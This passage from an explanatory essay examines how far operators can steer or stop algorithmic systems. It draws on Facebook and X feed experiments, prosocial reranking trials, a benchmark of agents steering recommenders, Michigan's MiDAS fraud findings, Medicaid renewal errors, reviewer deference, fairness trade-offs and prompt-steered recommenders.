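Facebook did influence speech, however. If the Polish party's estimate is right, a change in ranking made it write far more negative posts, though nobody at Facebook had chosen that direction. On this evidence, Facebook had considerable control over placement but often didn't use it, and it influenced speech without directing that influence well.

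### Showing less news

Meta's aim was more modest in 2021, when it decided to show less news and political content on Facebook. News articles are much easier to recognise than meaningful conversations, and Meta only had to rank the articles lower.

Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, collected 5.2 million posts by 40 news organisations, with 7.9 billion user reactions, and concluded that changes to Facebook's algorithm had made news less visible. They also collected posts from 21 pages that do not publish news. If reactions fall only on the news pages, a general decline in Facebook use is unlikely to be the cause.

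Reactions are an imperfect measure of visibility, because a post can reach many people who don't react to it. The comparison also can't fully rule out that the public lost interest in news after the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol. Still, the finding is consistent with what Meta had announced, and demotion normally reduces visibility. The finding is only about placement and doesn't show whether people became calmer or less informed.

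Meta announced in January 2025 that it would show more political content again. It can raise the ranking of news as easily as it lowered it, but it can't make publishers come back, and the feed can show only the news that somebody still posts. After the 2018 change, more than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that they could no longer rely on Facebook for traffic.

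## How far can a feed be steered in controlled experiments?

Facebook changed its rankings amid elections, a pandemic and shifts in what people posted, so it is hard to tell how much the new rankings affected what followed. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning users to different versions of a feed. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed caused the difference.

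Most of these experiments measure what people see and how they then feel about politics. In the standard question, people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people rate their own side and the other side. Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, and an effect of 0.03 would move them to about the 51st.

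### The 2020 election experiments

Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content. Yet their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

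Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested a narrower control on 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. They demoted everything from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. They chose the strongest demotion that would not leave some feeds nearly empty, and the share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. A stronger demotion would have made Facebook hard to use, so the operator's control was limited by what it could accept.

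Of the 17.5 percentage points that like-minded sources lost, politically neutral sources gained 10.3 and opposing sources 7.2. An operator who wanted people to hear their opponents would have had to promote those opponents directly. Users also engaged more readily with the like-minded posts they still saw. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on eight sets of political attitudes, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A technical problem caused the demotion to partly fail on 2 and 3 November, the day before the election and election day.

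Removing whole categories of content changed attitudes no more than this. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a trial in which removing all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds had no significant effect on polarisation. A later paper from the same collaboration, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

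The main criticism concerns the comparison feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day.

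Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The share of untrustworthy news was lower during 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency changes caused the whole drop and affected only the algorithmic feed, the difference without them would have been about 32%. This correction is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. If the emergency feed was milder than Facebook's usual one, the experiment could also have missed harm that the usual feed does to users' attitudes.

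Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The criticism is weaker against the experiment on like-minded sources, because both of its groups stayed on the algorithmic feed and presumably both got the emergency changes. There was also a dispute about the researchers' independence from Meta, although the company could not block publication. Michael Wagner, who evaluated the collaboration for the project, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited their independence, but he called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, according to Iyer.

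The emergency changes are evidence of negative control. Facebook seems to have cut the share of untrustworthy news considerably within weeks, although outsiders don't know when it made most of the changes or what each one did.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments removed something from the feeds of people, many of whom had used Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues warned that adding like-minded content might change attitudes more than removing it does, but for ethical reasons they tested only removal. An experiment on X tested both adding and removing, but with the whole algorithm rather than like-minded content alone.

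For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited American X users in the summer of 2023, when the platform let people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers worked without X's help, so they relied mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had kept to the assigned feed, and about 85% said they had.

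Switching on the algorithm moved an overall index of policy opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of users who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users who switched also became less favourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky and gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Party identification and affective polarisation did not change. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

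Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The estimated change was 0.017 standard deviations, again in the conservative direction, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small sample cannot explain this, since about three times as many people were in this comparison as in the one for switching the algorithm on.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological feed, and 58% fewer from news organisations. Among people who switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so posts from newly followed activists would keep appearing after the algorithm was switched off. The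 researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds that both groups had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. The feeds of people who had been on the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts.

This may also explain why the chronological feed had no political effect on Facebook, since people still followed the accounts the algorithm had led them to. Leaving a platform removes those accounts too, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised.

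The evidence that opinions persist is indirect, however, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The inference combines two groups that had chosen different feeds. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, and the result held. But people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may also differ in unrecorded ways, such as wanting more control, that affect how they respond to new content.

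The effect also doesn't prove that X's operator chose it. The experiment contains no evidence that anyone at X set out to change views on Ukraine, or knew in advance that the algorithm would, as positive control requires. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the conservative tilt could be a by-product of ranking posts by expected engagement. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content, years before Elon Musk bought the company. Someone at X may still have wanted the tilt, but an experiment that compares two feeds can't show whether an effect was intended.

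An operator who regretted such an effect would have to persuade people to unfollow accounts they had chosen.

### Demoting and promoting hostile posts

Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's permission by using a browser extension that intercepts posts before they appear on the screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to rerank the "For You" feeds of X users in the summer of 2024. They described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

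A language model scored every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. After three days of normal use, one experiment pushed these posts far down the feed for a week, and a parallel one inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

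| | Demotion | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts moved per user per day | 85.4 | 10.9 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, in degrees | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The demotion result complicates the division between blocking an outcome and bringing one about. The researchers only pushed posts down, yet they produced a result they had predicted, a warmer attitude to political opponents. An operator can therefore sometimes bring about a feeling through negative control alone, if it knows which posts cause the opposite feeling. The change was small, about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, and the researchers measured it the day after the experiment ended, so nobody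 knows how long it lasted. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys within the feed but not in the final survey.

Promotion appears to have a larger effect than reduction, relative to the change in exposure. A 23.1% increase in exposure cooled people's feelings by 2.48 degrees, while a 91.2% cut warmed them by only 2.11. If feelings had changed in proportion to exposure, the cut would have warmed them by nearly 10 degrees. But the confidence intervals are too wide to establish a difference. If the true effect of promotion was 0.17 degrees, the weak end of its interval, a proportional response to the cut would be a warming of only 0.7 degrees.

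The two treatments differed in the posts they used as well as in direction. The researchers could not search all of X for hostile posts to promote, so they took posts from other participants' feeds and chose ones that matched the reader's politics. The demoted posts could come from either side. Promoting hostility shows that someone with access to the ranking can make feelings worse, which is not what most operators say they want to do.

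### Promoting something better

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether promoting good content works. The researchers held a competition for ranking methods that might improve relations between political opponents, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. A browser extension applied these to Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and gave each of its 9,386 participants either one of the five rankings or the platforms' normal ones.

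In the table, a "bridging" post is one that software from Google's Jigsaw unit classified as showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Effects are in standard deviations, and a negative number means less polarisation.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves bridging posts and comments up | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves insults and outrage down | −0.042 |
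| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserts news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. All five estimates were in the same direction, which is encouraging, but less so than if they came from five separate experiments, because the rankings shared one control group and an unusual control group would have shifted every estimate. The researchers also tested ten main outcomes, which makes one false positive fairly likely.

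The feeds changed much more than the people who used them. The two bridging rankings moved the average item by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. Intergroup empathy, well-being and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

The news ranking shows most clearly how steering a feed can fail to have its intended effect. It was meant to increase people's knowledge of the news, and it did put news into their feeds. Their knowledge did not measurably improve, although polarisation fell. Each survey tested knowledge crudely, by asking people only to tell true headlines from false ones in a list of five, so it could have missed a small gain.

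However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the news and stereotype rankings. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that this may be because the team had no chance to refine the rankings with users, or because news about the other side is depressing. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X, and the team does not know why. The increase on X is evidence that a company's existing ranking does not always hold people's attention best.

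The team expects a larger effect if a platform adopts such a ranking. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Less polarised users might also share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists might write more constructively to reach an audience. The change in how politicians and journalists write is the least certain, since some publishers responded to Facebook's 2018 ranking by provoking arguments, and writers could learn to imitate whatever the bridging software ranks highly. Members of the team are now building feeds for Bluesky, a smaller social network, which may give some idea of how people respond to such a ranking in regular use.

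### Comparing demotion with promotion

The five rankings do not establish that demotion was responsible for the effects. Moving bridging posts up had a significant effect only when the researchers also moved toxic posts down, but the difference between those two rankings was not significant. The news ranking also reduced polarisation without singling out any posts for demotion, though the content it inserted pushed other posts further down.

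Comparing the trials is harder still. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues obtained by demoting hostile posts, but the 1.5 is a change in the gap in warmth between the two parties, while the 2.1 is a change in warmth towards the other party alone. The trials also differed in length (six months versus one week), platforms and participants. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people with at least 5% political content in their feeds, who had more to gain from the treatment.

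A fair comparison of demotion and promotion would change two groups' feeds by the same amount, for example by moving the same number of posts the same distance, with one group seeing fewer hostile posts and the other more constructive ones. None of these trials did this. Their results are compatible with demotion and promotion having equally strong effects, and neither had a measured effect of more than a few degrees on feelings towards political opponents.

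### Steering a recommender from outside

People without access to the ranking can influence a recommender only by what they click. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much influence this gives them. Its test, CtrlBench-Rec, has AI agents pose as users of a recommender whose workings they cannot see. The agents start with a short history, then in each round get a list of recommendations and choose what to click.

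The researchers begin with 100 agents, group those that behave alike, and have a language model combine each group's experience into one better-informed agent. The resulting 26 agents attempt three tasks. The first is to make the recommender show as many items as possible from a chosen set, such as all the war films in a catalogue. The second is to shift its recommendations towards a chosen mix of interests, and the third is to shift them from popular items towards rare ones.

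Zhou and colleagues ran the first task on two catalogues, one of films and one of toys and games. The table gives the percentage of target films that the agents had reached after 20 rounds with five recommender models.

| Recommender model | 26 random agents | 26 trained agents | 100 random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 2.9% | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| SASRec | 6.6% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| TwHIN-BERT | 7.2% | 12.1% | 12.6% |
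| BGE | 23.4% | 27.4% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.1% | 13.9% | 20.1% |

With every model, the trained agents outperformed an equal number of agents clicking at random. But 100 random agents reached more films than the 26 trained ones every time, which suggests that the number of agents matters more than their training. The choice of model made an even larger difference, as the trained agents reached about seven times as many targets with BGE as with NARM.

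In a longer run of 200 rounds, the best method levelled off at about 55% of the targets. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the recommender had too little information about the remaining items to connect them with anything the agents clicked. This limit applies to these agents and this set-up, and does not prove that the rest are unreachable. In the type of model that Curmei and colleagues studied, enough varied ratings can make every item reachable.

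Rare items were especially hard to reach. After 20 rounds, the trained agents had found three of the 44 film-noir titles (6.8%), compared with 19.6% of the war films. They had also found only 6.4% of the romances, although the catalogue has 471 of them. The researchers suggest that romances resemble so many other kinds of film that no set of clicks points clearly to them. Part of the reason may be that a large category takes more clicks to cover. The agents had found about 30 romances, ten times the number of film-noir titles.

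The agents had more success with general tastes. When an agent started with a strong preference that contradicted the target, its recommendations changed little at first but moved away from the old interest after about nine rounds. A user can apparently change the general direction of a feed more easily than get it to show a particular obscure item.

When the task was to escape popular items, the trained agents found rare items somewhat faster during the first 20 rounds. After 40 rounds, however, every method had found few, and the trained agents were only slightly ahead of random clicking. Zhou and colleagues therefore doubt that better-trained agents alone can overcome a recommender's bias toward popular items.

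These experiments used simulated users and data on films and shopping, so they don't test what the operator of a live social network could do. An operator can insert an obscure item directly, as X does with the prompts at the top of its feed. But inserting items one at a time would not make the recommender better at finding other obscure items. For that, the operator would have to change the model or the data it learns from.

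## Does the pattern hold for systems that decide about people?

Banning one video leaves almost everything else about a feed undecided, but many decision systems can only grant or deny, as with the bank loan mentioned earlier. In a single decision of this kind, positive and negative control are nearly the same, since ruling out one outcome leaves only the other.

The match is not exact, because an agency can also leave a case undecided. While the case is undecided, a current recipient keeps the benefit, but a new applicant goes without it. Halting a system that removes people from a program therefore protects them immediately, but halting one that admits people keeps applicants out.

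The gap between the two kinds of control reopens when the agency wants the right answer for everyone.

### A benefits example

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit and 9,000 of them are eligible. The system denies 450 of the eligible people and grants the benefit to 100 of the 1,000 ineligible people.

| What the agency does | Eligible people denied | Ineligible people granted | Wrong decisions |
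|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system running | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Suspends all denials | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suspends all grants | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Has staff recheck every denial | 90 | 190 | 280 |

Suspending denials prevents all 450 wrongful ones, and the agency can do it without knowing anything about any applicant. But the 900 people whom the system had correctly turned down now get the benefit too, so the total number of wrong decisions nearly doubles. The suspension is still the better choice if a wrongful denial does more than twice as much harm as a wrongful grant, as it easily could when the benefit is medical care.

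The last row assumes that staff catch 80% of the wrongful denials and mistakenly overturn 10% of the correct ones. It has the fewest errors, but to achieve this the agency needs staff who can tell which applicants are eligible.

Early in the pandemic, Michigan's unemployment agency accepted more wrongful grants so that it could pay people faster. It switched off "Fraud Manager", a tool that picks out suspicious claims. The Detroit Free Press article *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims* reports a total of up to $8.5 billion, though the missing tool may account for only part of it.

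### Michigan's fraud findings

A few years earlier, the same agency had made the opposite mistake. In 2013 it introduced the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. From that October, the system decided by itself whether people had obtained benefits by fraud, and it also set the penalties.

Some of the errors came from missing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a fault in importing records, which meant the system often accused people without all the information it needed. Others came from a rule that spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The rule turned this into $600 a week for all 13 weeks, so the person seemed to have been working while claiming to be unemployed.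 The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015, after about 22 months, and left such decisions to trained staff. By then the system had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 of them and found 93% of the automatic findings wrong.

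That figure became the best known, but it covers only the first part of the review. The agency finished in August 2017, two years after the stop, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It had re-examined 62,784 cases in which the accused person had not appealed, and reversed about 70% of the findings. The reversal rate was 85% for the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% for the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator.

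A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of these cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Each case had three possible answers (no debt, an honest mistake, or fraud), and cancelling a fraud finding did not settle which of the other two was right.

The reviewers also struggled to determine who had committed fraud. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency attributed 72% of one batch of reversals to the averaging rule. It dropped such cases unless the employer supplied wage figures for each week, which employers were often reluctant to do. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove.

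The agency began refunding $20.8 million. A separate lawsuit ended in a $20 million settlement, to which a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The claimants' law firm, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, says in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that more than 3,000 people share the settlement. They waited more than eight years for it after the agency stopped the automatic findings. The agency had expected to complete its new benefits system in 2025, but the system went into service on 9 November 2026, according to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026).

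Steve Gray, who helped expose the false accusations and later ran the agency, doubted that the state had simply lost control of its software. The share of jobless people in Michigan who qualified for benefits had fallen from 40% to 27% by 2019, and Gray told Bridge Michigan that this low rate was "baked into the system". But the state had passed laws restricting eligibility two years before it introduced MiDAS, so the fall is weak evidence about the software. Even so, a system can hurt people while doing roughly what its operator wanted.

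### The Medicaid renewals of 2023

Medicaid pays for health care for people with low incomes in the United States. The states run it under federal rules. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they removed almost nobody. Enrolment grew from 63.8 million in February 2020 to 86.2 million three years later, according to *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The condition ended on 31 March 2023, and states began checking everyone's eligibility again. GAO later reported that by September 2024 they had completed 89 million checks and removed about 27 million people.

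Federal rules require a state to try to renew each person's coverage from records it already has, such as wage data, before it asks for a form. In 29 states, the systems did this by household instead. Suppose a family's income is 180% of the federal poverty level. In most states, that is too high for the parents but well below the limit for the children, which is 255% in the median state. The records showed that the children qualified, but the system sent a form for the whole family and, if nobody returned it, ended the children's coverage too.

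On 30 August 2023, CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, sent every state a letter titled *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (CHIP is a related programme for children). CMS told states with this fault to pause the affected removals immediately, restore people's coverage without a gap, repair their systems and use a stopgap in the meantime. It gave them two weeks to report the problem.

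The letter required a broader block when a state could not identify who was affected. A state that could not quickly tell which members of a household it had wrongly removed had to reinstate the whole household. If it chose to suspend renewals but could not identify the affected families, it had to suspend all renewals. These broader blocks probably led to more wrongful grants, as in the benefits example.

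The stop and the first repairs were fairly quick. Thirty states had reported the fault by September, and nearly half a million people were due to regain coverage, according to the federal announcement reproduced in the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated*. GAO later counted 29 states and about 420,000 people, all of whom had regained coverage by January 2024, less than five months after the letter. CMS required 15 of the states to pause removals.

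Repairing the systems took much longer. In April 2024 some states were still checking individuals by hand. That September, *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026* (Tsai, 2024) gave states until that date, 40 months after the letter, to comply with all the renewal rules, including this one.

CMS officials told GAO that changes to these systems take time, often require new contracts and can have unintended effects. Manual overrides that some states added in 2020, to keep people from losing coverage during the pandemic, had such an effect. When normal checks resumed, this negative control disabled part of the process meant to produce correct decisions, because it prevented the systems from automatically renewing some people's coverage.

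None of this shows that the operators had lost control of the software. Illinois officials had not understood the federal guidance to require individual checks, so the state had programmed its system to check households. NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, said that the issue had not come up before, but GAO describes the requirement as long-standing and says that CMS had failed to notice the violations. The states could have had individual checks if they had known to ask for them and paid for the work. Errors also kept people in the programme who should have left it, as when a defect in California's system delayed the removal of about 175,000 people.

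Agencies can also bring about a result when they can define it from their own records. TechTarget's *Study: Auto-renewals in Medicaid prevented coverage losses* describes research in *Health Affairs* (November 2025), which found that a government effort to automate more renewals increased their number and reduced removals from Medicaid over paperwork. This is positive control over renewals, but it doesn't prove that each renewal was correct.

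Eligible people are still at risk of being wrongly removed from Medicaid. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 states' systems automatically close a case around the renewal date if no papers have arrived. In 38 states, staff or software flag papers that have arrived but haven't been processed, so the system leaves those cases open. From January 2027, 41 states must check many adults every six months instead of every twelve. If 2% of eligible people wrongly lost coverage at each check, two checks a year would raise the yearly risk from 2% to almost 4% (1 − 0.98²).

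Reversing a single error can be slow even though the agency only has to change "deny" to "grant". *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes the case of Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan who was eligible for Medicaid but lost out on it in 2025 because of a system error. The state reversed the decision only after months of complaints.

### Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

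Agencies often respond to such failures by having a person approve the system's decisions, and EU law will require human oversight of high-risk systems. A reviewer who overturns a wrongful denial both blocks the wrong decision and makes the right one, so review can provide positive control if reviewers notice which outputs are wrong.

In Michigan, the agency reversed 44% of the findings made by investigators and 85% of those made by the computer alone. The difference does not measure how much the investigators helped, because they may have received different kinds of cases. The computer had also opened every case the investigators handled, so they began each one with an accusation.

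The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983. Designers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more information, faster, than a person can, but then they ask a person to judge whether the computer is right. Bainbridge added that even highly motivated people can watch for rare faults for only about half an hour.

Later research on pilots, drivers and ships' crews found that people stop checking a system because it is usually right. This affects experts as much as novices, and training does little to prevent it. People who work with an obviously unreliable system stay more alert, but their alertness may not make up for its extra errors. If a system errs in 1% of cases and a complacent reviewer catches half of the errors, 0.5% of the final decisions are wrong. If it errs in 20% of cases and a watchful reviewer catches 90% of the errors, 2% are wrong.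 However, when the more accurate system wrongs someone, the reviewer is less likely to notice.

One way around the problem is to divide the decision, so that software does only what it does almost perfectly and people decide the rest. For example, a benefits agency could have software compare a claimant's wages with a limit and have staff judge whether the claimant meant to deceive anyone.

Recent findings are less discouraging than this argument suggests, but they show some of the expected deference. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked debt cases in which the debtor had not responded to the lawsuit. On the hardest of seven checks, which concerned the last payment and the legal time limit, AI assistance raised accuracy from 78% to at least 87%. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people who saw it tended to do slightly worse than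 people who worked without it.

Evidence from the courts is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and others in which people frequently overrode such advice. The 70% overstates the tool's influence if the judges would have made many of the same decisions anyway. The review also covers a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

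Overriding is not always an improvement either. According to the same review, some judges outperform the algorithm, and a model with additional information predicts their decisions better, which suggests that they use facts the algorithm lacks. Other judges do worse than the algorithm. An agency that simply encourages staff to overrule the system will get more harmful overrides as well as more helpful ones.

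The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial gap in them. The textbook recommends training reviewers on cases with known errors and ensuring that overruling the system does not harm their careers. The second recommendation is hard to meet where managers judge staff by the number of cases they finish.

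Reviewers cannot correct wrong decisions they never see, however skilled they are. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. In the benefits example, staff recheck only denials, so all 100 of the original wrongful grants remain.

It is uncertain how much of this applies in a busy office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. A caseworker with many files and a deadline may check less carefully than a study volunteer, or more carefully if the claimant is sitting across the desk.

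### Fairness targets that rule each other out

Sometimes an agency fails to get the result it wants because no system could produce it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove this for three targets that all sound like fairness between groups. Their theorem concerns scores that estimate how likely it is that something is true of a person, for example that a claimant owes money to the agency. The targets are:

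- Calibration within groups: in each group, 80% of the people with a score of 80% really owe money, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who owe nothing have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do owe money have the same average score in both groups.

The following invented scores are calibrated, but they fail both tests of balance. Each group has 1,000 people.

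| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 80% | 500, of whom 400 owe money | 200, of whom 160 owe money |
| People with a score of 20% | 500, of whom 100 owe money | 800, of whom 160 owe money |
| Share who owe money | 50% | 32% |
| Average score of those who owe nothing | 32% | about 24% |
| Average score of those who owe money | 68% | 50% |

If the agency investigates everyone with a score of 80%, it will investigate 20% of the people in group A who owe nothing, but only about 6% of those in group B. It could change the scores to close that gap, but then a score of 80% would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

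A little algebra shows why no cleverer scoring method can avoid this. Let *p* be the share of a group that owes money, *y* the average score of those people, and *x* the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to *p*, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y).

Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the system is always certain and always right. A system can therefore meet all three targets only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of people who owe money. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a system can come close to meeting all three only if one of these conditions nearly holds.

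The dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether defendants will be arrested again, was about these targets. Critics found that it was more likely to overstate the risk for Black defendants than for white ones. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, and both claims could be true.

An operator that misses one of the three targets may therefore still be in control, because it may have chosen another target and reached it. Missing a target would be better evidence of lost control if the operator had asked only for calibration, had suitable data and still could not achieve calibration. Replacing the software with caseworkers would not remove the conflict between the targets, since the theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

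However, the theorem does little to excuse the Medicaid errors. A risk score forecasts something nobody knows yet, but whether a family's income is below a limit is already a fact, and the states had records showing that many of the children they removed were eligible. For those children, the states had close to perfect prediction, and the three targets don't conflict when prediction is perfect.

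## Do written instructions to language models restore positive control?

The Medicaid systems broke a rule that fits in one sentence: check each person's eligibility, not the household's. Programmers still had to turn that rule into code. Facebook had a harder version of this problem in 2018, because it wanted meaningful conversation but could only program its ranking system to count things like comments. With a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, an operator can describe the desired result in words. It can ask for friendly exchanges between people who know each other, and the model can read each post and judge whether it fits. If the model judges well, the operator no longer has to find a measurable action, such as a click, that correlates with the desired result.

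*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and describes this change for both users and operators. Users can state what they want instead of adjusting a diversity setting. Operators can change how many categories the recommendations cover by editing a prompt, the text that instructs the model, which might once have required retraining the model. But many of the operator-side systems in the survey still depend on numerical weights. X's ranking model, Phoenix, also depends on them, even though it derives from a language model.

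### From a sentence to a ranking

In one common design, a language model reads a list of what the user has watched and writes a short profile of their tastes. The user can edit this profile, for example by adding "no war films". The system then ranks films by how well they fit the profile. It can use a language model to predict the user's rating of each film. A much faster method is to turn the profile and each film's description into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and put the closest matches first.

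A large platform can't have a language model read every post for every request. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, avoid this by having a language model judge in advance how well films match simulated requests, and training a faster model on 220,000 of these examples. The match with the user's request then becomes one more term in the usual score:

Score = usual score + w × match with the request

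They got better results by ranking the films once by each measure and taking a weighted average of the two positions. Suppose film A ranks 1st by the usual score and 200th by how well it matches the request, while film B ranks 50th and 5th. If the request counts for 10%, A averages 20.9 and B 45.5, so A comes first. B overtakes A once the request counts for more than about 20%. The user writes the request, but whoever sets the percentage decides how much the request matters. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users set it.

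A request for "movies with a green ogre" returned two Shrek films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. In a trial with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied with their recommendations, and engagement did not fall.

### Asking for more and asking for less

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested the profile design on 94 topics, of which 19 were film genres and 75 were content warnings, such as "the dog dies", taken from a website where viewers report upsetting scenes. For each topic, the researchers took the profiles of ten real users and added a sentence asking for more or less of that topic. The system then ranked 100 films of similar popularity, half of which contained the topic.

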